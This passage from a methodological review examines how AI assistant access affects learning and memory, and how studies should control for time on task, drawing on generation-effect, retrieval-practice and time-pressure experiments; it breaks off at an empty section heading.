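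The estimated effect of AI access on homework can differ from its estimated effect on an exam taken without AI. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 75 students in a course on mathematical proof early access to a chatbot and a tool that comments on written proofs, while 78 waited until after the next exam. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On the exam, which students took without AI, the early group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 5.60 to a gain of 0.66.

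Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score 3.02 points lower, even after adjustment for the previous exam and for students' confidence at the start. This association is statistically clearer than the randomized result but much harder to interpret. Less confident students sent more messages, and students who struggled with the material after the previous exam would probably have asked for more help and scored lower. Chen and colleagues think the association is probably due to students letting the chatbot do their reasoning, and they advise against using open-ended chatbots as tutors. The randomized comparison can't support that advice, because students received both tools together.

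Counting messages is also a crude way to measure A. In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, the amount of independent reasoning appeared to explain how much people's ability changed, but the number of requests to the AI did not.

### Encouragement designs

Researchers can't force people to think, but they can randomly encourage some of them to. In an encouragement design, chance decides who gets a push towards some behaviour, and the push serves as what economists call an instrumental variable. If it affects scores only by changing the behaviour, then:

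effect of the behaviour = difference in scores / difference in behaviour

Contractor and Reyes used the effect of access to AI to estimate the effect of using it. Access raised scores on the immediate test by an average of 7.2 percentage points, but only about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, and almost nobody in the control group did. If access made no difference to students who didn't use AI, the whole gain came from the 70% who did, and their average gain was about 7.2 / 0.7 = 10.3 points. The paper's full calculation gives 10.4.

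This is the effect of using AI on people who used it only because they were given access. It doesn't show which way of using AI helps. Contractor and Reyes also compared different uses, but students chose how they used AI, and the group that used it only to do the work for them was 9% of users, or about seven people.

To learn about the thinking people still do themselves, a study would have to give everyone in the AI group the same assistant and randomly ask half of them, for example, to attempt each problem before consulting it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that used instructions, prompts or required note-taking to steer learners towards more instructive ways of using an AI tool. In four of them, steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. Random assignment is enough to show that steering caused these gains, but dividing the gain by the change in people's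 thinking requires further assumptions, which can fail in several ways.

The push may change AI use too little to give a reliable estimate. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, tried four ways of briefly teaching programming students to ask AI for help with learning instead of for solutions. The share of learning-oriented prompts rose by between 8 and 51 percentage points, depending on the method, and the gains were still there six weeks later, but final exam scores did not differ. If one method's students had scored one point higher by luck, dividing that point by 0.51 would give an estimated effect of about 2 points, while dividing it by 0.08 would give 12.5.

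The push may also affect scores through time, because people who must attempt each problem first will probably spend longer on the task. A higher score could then come from the extra minutes as well as from the extra thinking. Some people may do the opposite of what they are asked, which would make the formula invalid because it assumes that nobody does. Since A has several components, a single push can't separate the effect of planning more from the effect of checking more.

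A tight time limit would be a bad instrument for reliance on AI. Padmakumar and colleagues found that hurried developers handed more of their work to AI, but a tight limit also leaves people less time to read the assistant's explanations, so it can lower their scores even if they don't rely on the assistant more.

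## What research on memory and practice predicts, and how it controlled for time

In most experiments, people remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if someone gives it to them. But producing an answer usually takes longer than reading one, so the extra time could explain the benefit. Memory researchers faced this objection decades before anyone raised it about AI, and they have tested it in several ways.

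### Practice that is harder and teaches more

In 1994 Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve learning. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), for instance, taught students formulas for the volumes of several solids. Some students practised one solid at a time, so they always knew which formula to use. Others got the problems in mixed order and had to work out which formula applied. During practice, the first group solved 89% of the problems and the second 60%. A week later, the first group solved 20% and the second 63%.

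Physical skills show a similar pattern. *Retrieval attempts enhance learning regardless of time spent trying to retrieve* (Vaughn, Hausman and Kornell, 2016) describes an experiment in which children threw beanbags at a target on the floor, either always from one distance or from several. The children who practised from several distances did better on the final test, even though the test used the distance at which the others had always practised. Soderstrom and Bjork point out that the same change to practice can have opposite effects on performance and learning.

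The students who practised one solid at a time never had to choose a formula, and a user whose assistant supplies finished answers doesn't have to choose a method either. She should practise smoothly but then struggle when she has to pick a method herself, and she may not expect this. In another experiment that Vaughn and colleagues describe, people learning to recognize painters' styles expected to do better if they saw each painter's pictures together, but mixing the painters worked far better.

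In *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, Schindler and Richter (2023) examine a theory that a difficulty helps learning only if it prompts a kind of thinking that the later test requires and that the person wasn't already doing. They pooled 20 studies in which people had to repair a damaged text instead of reading it intact. With factual texts, putting scrambled sentences back in order helped much more (g = 0.77) than filling in missing letters (g = 0.23). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. According to the theory, factual texts already draw attention to single facts, so readers gain more from having to work out how the facts connect.

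By this standard, some of the difficulty that people without an assistant face in AI experiments is useless. The control group in Shen and Tamkin's fourth pilot lost minutes to text formatting, which was extra work that taught them nothing about Trio. An assistant that handled only such chores might save time without reducing learning much.

### Producing an answer instead of reading it

The generation effect is the finding that people remember words they have produced better than words they have read. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 students a stack of 100 cards. Half the students saw two related words on each card, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other half saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply a synonym starting with that letter. Everyone said both words aloud. On an immediate test, the students who had supplied the words recognized more of them.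 In a later experiment with rhyming pairs, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of the words they had read.

Some earlier researchers had let people choose any words, and people may pick words they find easy to remember. Slamecka and Graf made the clues so narrow that both groups ended up with the same words. They also left the words that students got wrong, about 6%, out of the scoring. An AI experiment can't safely exclude failures this way, because people without an assistant may fail many of the tasks, which would leave only the tasks they found easy.

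*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 310 experiments. On average, people remembered 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. Small studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean that some disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for this lowers the gap from 10 points to 8. For numbers, such as the answers to sums, the gap was 21 points. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* also found a benefit for multiplication, which is closer than learning word pairs to what people do with an assistant.

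How hard people had to work made no detectable difference to the benefit of generating an answer. In the studies that compared easy and difficult versions of a task, the advantage was 18 points in the easy version and 17 in the difficult one. The benefit seems to come from producing the answer at all, so struggling longer may add little.

Someone who receives a finished answer should remember it less well than someone who works it out, even a few minutes later. The loss could be larger with an AI assistant than in these experiments, because Slamecka and Graf's readers had to say every answer aloud, whereas an AI user can paste one in without looking at it. But the experiments mostly tested memory for the answer itself, so they are much weaker evidence about whether someone could find the bug in a different program.

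### Recalling instead of rereading

Retrieval practice means recalling something one has already studied, for example by taking a test. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two short passages for seven minutes each. The students then spent another seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. A third of the students took the final test five minutes later, a third after two days and a third after a week.

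| Delay before the final test | Recalled after rereading | Recalled after a practice test | Advantage of the practice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% | −6 points |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% | 14 points |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% | 14 points |

Rereading led to better scores on a test five minutes later but clearly worse scores on a test two days later, so a researcher who tested everyone immediately would have recommended the wrong method for longer-term retention.

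Rereading is a fairly passive way to study, so Karpicke and Blunt (2011) compared retrieval practice with a more demanding method, drawing concept maps (diagrams of how the ideas in a text connect). Both groups studied for the same total time. A week later, the students who had practised retrieval did better, including on questions that required inference.

An assistant spares people from recalling things they have already seen, such as the name of a function they read about ten minutes earlier. If Roediger and Karpicke's result carries over, missing this retrieval practice should do little harm at first and more after a few days. So the deficits that researchers have found in AI users within minutes of the task look more like the generation effect, which appears at once. If missing retrieval practice adds to these deficits, they should grow over the following days. Only experiments with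 a delayed test can show whether they do.

Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) note that studies of the generation effect and the testing effect have similar designs. Slamecka and Graf had already suggested that someone who completes "rapid–f" is recalling a word from general knowledge. The difference between generating and recalling matters for an AI study because a learner who is new to the library can't recall anything about it yet. She can only generate at first, and the benefits of recall come later in the session.

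### Giving both conditions the same time

The most direct way to answer the time objection is to make both conditions equally long. Roediger and Karpicke did this in the experiment above, allowing seven minutes each for rereading and the practice test. If anything, the comparison favoured rereading. *Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect* (2018) explains that rereading shows students the whole passage again, whereas a test without feedback exposes them only to what they can recall, which was about 70% of the passage in this experiment.

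Their second experiment found a larger effect but did not match the time. One group read a passage in four periods of five minutes, and another read it in one such period and then took three ten-minute tests. After a week, the second group recalled 61% and the first 40%. But the second group had spent 35 minutes on the passage and the first only 20. The readers had gone through the text 14 times on average and the test group about three times, so the test group's extra minutes didn't bring extra reading. Still, anyone who wants evidence that recall beats rereading in equal time should cite the first experiment. (The readers were also more confident. They rated how well they would remember the passage at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.0 in the test group.)

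Carrier and Pashler (1992), in *The influence of retrieval on retention*, gave each item the same amount of time in two conditions. In one, people saw both members of a pair together, for example a foreign word and its English translation. In the other, they saw the first member alone, tried to recall the second, and saw it after five seconds. People in the second condition had less time with the answer but remembered more. Their advantage was similar after five minutes and after 24 hours. Roediger and Karpicke's reversal may therefore depend on tests without feedback, which leave people no chance to relearn what they have forgotten.

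Another control is to give the easier condition more study than the harder one. In *The "pure-study" learning curve* (2012), people who only studied received additional study trials, but people who alternated between studying and taking tests still remembered more, both immediately and later. If their advantage came from extra exposure, the additional trials should have removed it.

Researchers studying the generation effect usually fix how long each item stays in view. Slamecka and Graf gave half the students in their first experiment four seconds per card, while the others turned each card over as soon as they had said the second word. The timed students recognized 75% of the words and the others 79%, and the advantage of generating words over reading them did not differ detectably between the two groups. Slamecka and Graf concluded that time could not explain the advantage. Under the four-second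 limit, readers even had longer to rehearse, because they could see the answer from the start. But each combination of conditions had only six students, far too few to rule out a moderate interaction.

McCurdy and colleagues had many more experiments to compare:

| | Remembered after reading | Remembered after generating | Advantage of generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time per item | 47.6% | 56.5% | 8.9 points |
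| Own pace | 48.1% | 64.0% | 15.9 points |

The generation effect still appears when time is fixed, but it is 44% smaller (p = 0.001). The readers remembered about 48% either way, so the whole difference comes from the people who generated. Perhaps they took longer when they could and the extra time helped them, in which case experiments without a limit exaggerate the effect of generating. The fixed times may also have cut some of them off before they had finished thinking, in which case experiments with a limit understate it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because the experiments with and without a limit may also have differed in their tasks and materials.

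The pattern doesn't hold for longer texts. Schindler and Richter found an average benefit of 0.45 in studies that limited learning time and 0.37 in studies that didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. They conclude that time on task does not explain why repairing a text helps. Karpicke and Smith (2012) similarly describe retrieval practice as better than spending the same time on repeated study.

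### Where attention goes within the time

Equal time on each item doesn't guarantee equal attention. In many generation experiments, each person generates some of the words on a list and reads the others. Slamecka and Katsaiti (1987) argued that people find the generated words more important and keep rehearsing them while they are supposed to be reading the next one. This "displaced rehearsal" takes up part of the four seconds that each read word is in view. If it fully explained why people remember generated words better, that advantage would vanish when one group only generates and another only reads, and in some experiments it did.

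Hirshman and Bjork (1988) also found that having the same people do both inflates the effect. Besides attention, they suggest that recalling some words during the test can get in the way of recalling others.

The pooled results suggest that Slamecka and Katsaiti were partly right. McCurdy and colleagues found an advantage for generating of 14.4 points when the same people generated and read, and 7.3 points, still clearly above zero, when separate groups did each. An earlier meta-analysis by Bertsch and colleagues (2007) found a similar drop, from d = 0.50 to d = 0.28.

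An AI study can have the same problem if each participant does some tasks with the assistant and some without. While the assistant is doing one task, a participant may still be thinking about the previous one, which she had to do alone. Her later scores would then exaggerate the harm, because the task she did alone would have received some of the attention that belonged to the other. The main AI experiments so far avoid this by assigning people to separate groups, so the 7 points are a better benchmark for them than the 14.

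### Yoked controls

A single fixed time may not suit both conditions. Ten minutes may be too short for someone solving a problem but more than someone reading the solution needs. Yoking removes the need to choose one time for everybody. The researcher pairs each person in one condition with someone in the other, who gets exactly as long as the first person took. If Ana takes 31 minutes to solve the practice problems, her partner Ben gets 31 minutes with the solutions. Both groups therefore have the same average and spread of times.

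If participants are paired at random, Ben's time is unrelated to his own skill. Yoking therefore avoids the bias of comparing people who happened to take equally long.

It can introduce another bias, though. Ana stopped when she had finished, but her 31 minutes may be far too short for Ben. The psychologist Russell Church warned in 1964 that random differences between partners can produce a systematic difference between the groups.

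Suppose half of all learners need 20 minutes to master the material and half need 40, whichever condition they are in. Anyone who has enough time scores 80, and a slow learner who gets only 20 minutes scores 50. People who set their own pace all score 80. Among their yoked partners, a quarter are slow learners paired with fast ones, so the average is:

0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5

The yoked group seems to have learned 7.5 points less, although both conditions teach equally well. Some fast learners receive extra time, but it can't offset this deficit because they have already mastered everything. If the researcher measured everyone's speed beforehand and paired slow learners with other slow learners, the false deficit would disappear.

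### What happens when researchers cut the time

Fixing or yoking the times shows whether an effect remains when both conditions last equally long. To learn whether hurrying weakens the effect, researchers also have to vary the time. Vaughn and colleagues did so with 60 trivia facts, such as the country where dominoes were invented. For 15 of the facts, people just saw the answer. For the others, they first had 5, 10 or 30 seconds to try to recall it, and then saw the answer for at least four seconds and as long as they liked.

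Earlier studies had suggested that longer attempts would help, since people remembered answers better if they had taken longer to find them. But the researchers in those studies had not assigned the times, and people spend longer on difficult questions. Vaughn and colleagues randomly assigned how long each question stayed open.

Trying to recall an answer helped people remember it later. On a test soon afterwards, people knew 84% of the answers they had tried to recall and 76% of those they had only read. A second group, tested after 48 hours, knew 64% and 56%. People used extra time when they had it, since they found more of the answers when they could search for longer, but in both experiments their test scores were about the same whether the attempt had lasted 5, 10 or 30 seconds.

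The comparison between trying and reading did not control for time. People spent about 7 seconds on a fact they only read, about 12 on one they tried for 5 seconds, and about 37 on one they tried for 30. But if 25 extra seconds of trying made no difference, the first 5 probably helped because people made an attempt, not because they spent more time.

In two further experiments, people remembered more when they saw each answer for 7 seconds than when they saw it for 2. In the experiment with an immediate test, the extra seconds helped most when people had only read the answer (p = 0.04 for the interaction). The gap between trying to answer first and only reading was also wider in this experiment (81% versus 64%) than in the earlier one, where people had looked at each answer for about 7 seconds.

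This is the closest memory research comes to direct evidence on hurrying, and it suggests that a shortage of time does the most harm to people who rely on a finished answer. A brief attempt seemed to protect some of the learning even when people could only glance at the answer. If the same holds for AI, hurrying past the assistant's explanation should widen the deficit, but less so for people who first try the problem themselves. *Effects of generation on immediate memory span* (Schweickert, McDaniel and Riegler, 1994) also suggests that a useful attempt can be short, since fairly brief presentation times were enough to produce a generation effect on a delayed test.

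This evidence has two limits. Vaughn and colleagues' participants didn't know in advance how long each question would stay open, so the experiment shortened their time without creating a deadline they could feel. It therefore can't show how being told to work quickly affects people. Also, five seconds is enough time to search one's memory for a country, but not to try out an approach to a programming problem.

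Memory experiments also differ from AI experiments in the feedback that follows a failed attempt. Vaughn and colleagues showed all participants the right answer, whether or not they had found it. In an AI experiment, a control participant who runs out of time on a programming task may never see a correct solution. Whether the control group or the AI group loses more from a tight time limit probably depends on how many controls finish and whether the researcher shows them a solution at the end.

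### When a finished answer teaches more

The strongest evidence against withholding answers comes from worked examples, which are problems shown with complete step-by-step solutions. In algebra experiments by Sweller and Cooper (1985), some students alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem, while others solved all the problems themselves. The students given worked examples spent much less time practicing. Afterwards, they solved problems with the same structure faster and with fewer errors, but they had no such advantage on problems with a different structure.

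These students got more help, spent less time and learned more. The usual explanation is that a novice searching for a solution has to keep the goal and several possible moves in mind, which leaves little capacity for noticing how the method works. Once people know the method, the advantage of extra help shrinks, and solving problems without it can become the better practice. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

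An assistant's complete solution could serve as a worked example. Sweller and Cooper's students had to study each example and then solve a similar problem alone, but someone with an assistant can submit the solution and ask for the next one.

Researchers also disagree about whether retrieval practice helps with complex material. Van Gog and Kester (2012) taught students problem-solving with either worked examples alone or worked examples alternating with practice problems. The two groups did equally well after five minutes, but after a week the students who had only studied examples were ahead, the opposite of what Roediger and Karpicke had found with prose. Van Gog and Sweller (2015) argued that the benefit of testing shrinks or disappears as material becomes more complex, meaning that learners must consider more connected elements at once. Karpicke and Aue (2015) replied that many experiments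 had found the benefit with complex texts, and that van Gog and Sweller had overlooked much of this evidence. Rawson (2015) also defended the effect. In a recent review, Karpicke (2025) reports benefits across many kinds of material and in real classrooms, though he is a party to the dispute.

The generation effect is less certain for complex material too. In Schindler and Richter's analysis, the average benefit was close to zero (g = 0.05) for texts of more than 900 words. For questions that went beyond what the text stated, it was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.57. These averages are based on only 12 and 6 results, respectively, so they don't show that the benefit is absent. But they are a reason not to expect effects in programming or mathematics as large as those found with word pairs.

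Some of the conflict comes from the stage of learning. Retrieval practice starts after people have studied the material, while worked examples help people who don't yet know what to do. Koedinger and Aleven (2007) call the resulting problem of when to help the "assistance dilemma". They worked on tutoring software that can give or withhold a hint at every step of a problem. Too much help lets the student avoid thinking, and too little leaves her stuck. The better choice depends on the situation, so researchers have to find out when giving information works and when withholding it does.

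Prior knowledge therefore matters in an AI experiment. Suppose a study includes equal numbers of beginners, who gain 10 points from seeing full solutions, and more advanced learners, who lose 10. The average effect would be zero, and the assistant would seem to make no difference. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were experienced in Python but new to Trio, so the research on worked examples doesn't clearly predict whether a finished solution should have helped or harmed them. Testing relevant knowledge before the task would let researchers estimate the assistant's effect separately for beginners and more advanced learners.

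## Choosing and varying the time limit

To estimate how the assistant and the time limit interact, a study needs both a tight limit and an ample one. What counts as tight or ample depends on the task, since ten seconds is plenty for comparing two photographs of faces and an hour is short for building a web application. Researchers therefore have to set the limits by observing how long people take to do the same task without one.

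### Setting the limits from an untimed pilot

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) based their time limits on how long people took without one. In a first pilot, 60 people did a reading and writing task, some with a chatbot and some without, and took 20 minutes on average. The researchers then chose 10 minutes as the tight limit and 30 as the ample one, and tried both on another 280 people in three further pilots.

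Relying on one average can go wrong, because some people are much slower than average and because an assistant may speed people up. Suppose ten people do a pilot with an assistant and ten without, and these (invented) times result:

| | Minutes each person took | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 19, 21, 24, 27, 34 | 20 |
| With the assistant | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 17 | 11 |

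The average completion time for all twenty people is 15.5 minutes. A tight limit of half the average, about 8 minutes, would stop everyone without the assistant. An "ample" limit of one and a half times the average, about 23 minutes, would still stop three of the ten people without the assistant and nobody with it.

It is safer to base the ample limit on the slowest people in the slower group, which here means at least 35 minutes. A somewhat generous limit is wise because people paid a flat fee may rush even through an untimed pilot.

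The tight limit is harder to choose. If most people without the assistant never reach the tested material, their scores will reflect how far they got rather than how well they learned. To avoid this, researchers can put the tested material early in the task or pick a limit that most people can meet by hurrying. People speed up when they see a clock, so researchers need a pilot with the limit in place to find out how many will meet it.

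Shen and Tamkin's 35-minute limit was about 1.4 times their control group's average time, close to the ratio Zhi and colleagues used for ample time. By that standard, the limit alone would not have hurried most of the developers.

### Checking that people felt the difference

People can rush without running out of time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. In one condition, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. People took about 30 seconds per review without the limit and about 20 with it. They also made poorer use of the advice under the limit, which Haduong and Smith attributed to rushing. If the researchers had only counted the people who ran out of time, they would have missed most of this.

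A better check is to ask all participants, after the practice phase and before the test, how rushed they felt. The ratings should differ clearly between the two limits. Researchers should also compare ratings between people with and without the assistant, because 10 minutes may feel comfortable to one group and far too short to the other. Zhi and colleagues report that people in the later pilots found 10 minutes too short and 30 minutes enough, but they don't give the ratings.

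Behaviour provides a second check. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had people uncover an X-ray image with the mouse and recorded how much of it each person inspected before deciding. A programming study might similarly record whether people ran the code before submitting it. But researchers should not use either check to drop people from the analysis, since that would undo the random assignment.

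Each person should also work under only one limit. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 159 people logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. The session had four five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in every other block. Once people had worked with the timers, they kept up the faster pace in the blocks without them. In their second experiment, with 316 people, the researchers therefore gave each person timers throughout or not at all.

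### Fixed sessions and caps

The developers had a 35-minute cap, so anyone who finished early could move on. Zhi and colleagues kept everyone at the task until the time ran out, as Contractor and Reyes did with their students. A deficit measured under a cap therefore includes any loss from stopping sooner, which a fixed session prevents.

A time cap is closer to office work, where trainees can move on once they finish a task. A fixed session could make an assistant look less harmful than it is in everyday use, because participants who finish early may spend the remaining time reading the solution.

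Researchers who control neither the minimum nor the maximum time may be unable to interpret their results. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment on whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's values. The conversation required at least five messages, so the chatbot groups spent 12.4 to 13.7 minutes on that phase, while the comparison group spent 9.1 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the extra time.

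Even with fixed sessions, a person who gets 10 minutes instead of 30 is more rushed and has 20 fewer minutes with the material. To vary only the time pressure, researchers can give everyone the same session length and use timers to suggest a faster pace to some participants. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, everyone worked for 20 minutes, but half the participants saw a countdown for the session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. Nothing happened when the 60 seconds ran out. People without AI advice averaged 86 seconds per puzzle with no timers and 44 seconds with them.

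The drawback for a study of learning is that people who work faster complete more puzzles in the same time. At those speeds, someone would complete about 27 puzzles in 20 minutes with the timers and 14 without. Giving everyone the same number of puzzles would solve this, but the hurried group would then practise for less time. A researcher can hold either practice time or the number of problems constant, and has to state which one was chosen.

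### Ten or thirty minutes with a chatbot

In the main experiment by Zhi and colleagues, 393 people played city council members. A company had contaminated the local water and was offering money for the clean-up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents about the case, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had to write an essay justifying their decision to accept or reject the offer.

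Each person was randomly assigned a time limit of 10 or 30 minutes and access to a chatbot for the first third of the session, the final third, all of it, or none of it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could answer questions about all seven documents. Participants earned $12 an hour under both limits.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition. A language model scored the essays, and its scores agreed fairly well with one researcher's scores for a sample of 100 participants. After the essay, participants had to write down, without the chatbot, the main idea of every document they could remember. They earned one point for each correct summary and half a point for each partly correct one, up to a maximum of seven points.

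| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

The chatbot's effect on essay scores depended on the time limit (F(3,381) = 6.39, p < 0.001; F measures differences between groups relative to variation within them). People who had the chatbot throughout scored 0.74 points higher than people who never had it when the limit was 10 minutes, but 1.05 points lower when it was 30. Comparisons between individual groups gave weaker evidence. With 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start was reliably better only than getting it late, and with 30 minutes no two groups differed reliably.

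However, the essays written with the chatbot measure performance, not learning. People without the chatbot offered 2.1 more arguments when they had 30 minutes instead of 10. For people who had it throughout, the extra time added only 0.07 arguments that the chatbot had not also supplied. This result can help someone decide when to start using a chatbot, but it doesn't show what people can do without one afterward.

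### What people remembered

The recall scores come from an unassisted test, so they bear more directly on the deficit. People who had the chatbot throughout recalled 0.26 fewer documents than people who never had it under the 10-minute limit, and 0.96 fewer under the 30-minute limit. The second gap is statistically significant and the first is not. It is tempting to conclude that ample time widened the gap, but that requires testing the difference between the two gaps:

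growth of the gap = (2.99 − 2.03) − (2.11 − 1.85) = 0.96 − 0.26 = 0.70

Each of the four averages has a standard error (the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if one repeated the experiment) of 0.22 or 0.23. Together they give:

standard error of the growth = √(0.22² + 0.22² + 0.22² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.45

The 95% confidence interval for the growth therefore runs from about −0.2 to 1.6. If the time limit made no difference to the gap, about 12 in 100 such experiments would produce a change at least as large as the one observed. Zhi and colleagues report that access and time each affected recall, but they report no interaction. Their data suggest, but do not establish, that the gap grows with more time.

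The results are still inconclusive when all eight groups are used. Comparing everyone who had the chatbot from the start with everyone who began alone gives a growth of 0.53, with a standard error of about 0.32. A study would need roughly 650 people in the four groups with continuous access or none to have an 80% chance of detecting a true growth of 0.70, and this one had 205.

Participants took two other tests without the chatbot. In one they saw the titles of the documents and judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of each. In the other they decided whether eight statements about the case were right or wrong. The table compares people who never had the chatbot with people who had it throughout, and a positive gap means the chatbot group did worse.

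| Unassisted test | Gap, 10 min | Gap, 30 min | Growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (documents out of 7) | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Judging the documents (percentage points) | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Right or wrong (percentage points) | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 4.8 |

The chatbot group did slightly better on the right-or-wrong statements under both time limits, so using the chatbot did no measurable harm to people's grasp of the facts, even if it affected their memory of the documents.

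The small gaps at 10 minutes may partly be floor effects, which occur when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores near the bottom and differences can't show. With 10 minutes, all four groups recalled about two of the seven documents. Individual scores varied by about 1.6 documents, so many people probably recalled one or none, and using a chatbot could not lower those scores much. The same problem is clearer on the right-or-wrong test, where all four groups got between 50% and 53% right under the tight limit and guessing would give 50%.

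A task that is too easy can hide an effect, as can one that is too hard. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, suspect that their first attempt at the experiment failed because people were already so good at the task that help could add little. The remedy for both problems is to pilot the test itself. People who practised without the assistant under the tight limit should score well above the bottom, and those who had ample time should score well below the top.

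Recalling documents also doesn't measure skill, since a person could forget all seven and still have become better at spotting an unreliable source. To measure skill, the researchers would have had to give everyone a new case with new documents and no chatbot. The recall gap may reflect how much people read. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people who never had it.

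### What this does to the hurry explanation

If hurry caused the deficit, the deficit should shrink when people have enough time. Instead, the recall gap grew from 0.26 documents under the tight limit to 0.96 with ample time. The confidence interval makes it unlikely that the gap is more than about 0.2 documents larger under the tight limit. The results are only weak evidence that ample time widens the gap, but they count fairly strongly against hurry having caused most of it.

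The gap at 30 minutes is about 0.6 standard deviations, not far from the 0.74 that Shen and Tamkin found, and it appeared even though people had 50% more time than the average person took without a limit. Both groups spent the same 30 minutes, so leaving early cannot explain why the chatbot users remembered less. A deficit can therefore arise without time pressure, at least in memory of what one has read.

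With 20 more minutes, people without the chatbot recalled 0.88 more documents, and people who had it throughout recalled 0.18 more. As in the spreadsheet case, the tight limit seems to have hurt people more when they worked alone. Vaughn and colleagues' trivia experiments suggested the opposite, but everyone in them saw the answers. Someone with ten minutes to read seven documents and write an essay may not get to every document, but a chatbot can at least summarize the ones she misses.

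The experiment can't show whether speed instructions or flat pay enlarge the deficit, because participants couldn't leave early and so gained nothing by being quick.

### Time pressure and reliance on AI advice

Time pressure could still matter indirectly, by making people rely more on AI. Researchers have studied this mostly with quick decisions in which a person can accept or reject an AI's recommendation. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) hypothesized that people who know something the AI doesn't can move away from its prediction if they have more time. Swaroop and colleagues report that longer times did reduce the prediction's influence.

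The effect of a time limit seems to depend on when the advice arrives. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the advice came before people's own inspection, the shorter time lowered performance with or without the aid, but when it came afterwards, the shorter time lowered performance only for people who had no aid.

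In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, when people saw the AI's advice immediately, timers raised the share of wrong or second-best recommendations they accepted from 41% to 59%. When people had to answer first, the share rose only from 36% to 44%, which could easily be chance. A first attempt may therefore protect people from leaning on the AI when they are hurried, but this has not been shown conclusively, because the two rises differ by 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 9.

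In other experiments, less time did not simply lead to more reliance. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had for a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to reconsider, perhaps because changing one's mind also takes time. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, hurried people who saw an AI-written explanation were worse at both taking correct advice and resisting incorrect advice, which is different from using the advice more.

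In pathology, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. These figures are so close to those in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the two papers may describe the same participants. A reviewer should check this before counting the papers as separate evidence.

The successor studies from 2025 and 2026 have not found a larger effect. In the completed experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their decision in 17.7% of cases after the shortest viewing time and 14.8% after the longest. Part of this increase arose because hurried people made more mistakes at first and so disagreed with the system more often. The researchers found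 no significant rise in how often people accepted the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time.

Padmakumar and colleagues' comparison of one-hour and four-hour limits is still the clearest experimental evidence that time pressure increases delegation in longer work. A recent field study is less conclusive. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, classified 962 prompts that 105 first-year software engineering students recorded in journals of their AI use. Students handed over the whole problem in 19.8% of prompts in weeks with a deadline and 13.3% in other weeks, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the tendency of prompts from the same student to resemble each other (p = 0.13).

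## Deciding what participants are told and paid for

Two people can spend the same 35 minutes on a task and learn different amounts if one is trying to finish it and the other is trying to understand it. Suppose the manager still wants the spreadsheet before noon but puts the trainee in charge of maintaining its formulas from next week. The trainee now has a reason to spend the forty minutes the assistant saved her on finding out what went wrong. Researchers give participants similar reasons, sometimes unintentionally, through instructions, pay and announced tests.

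### Learning goals and performance goals

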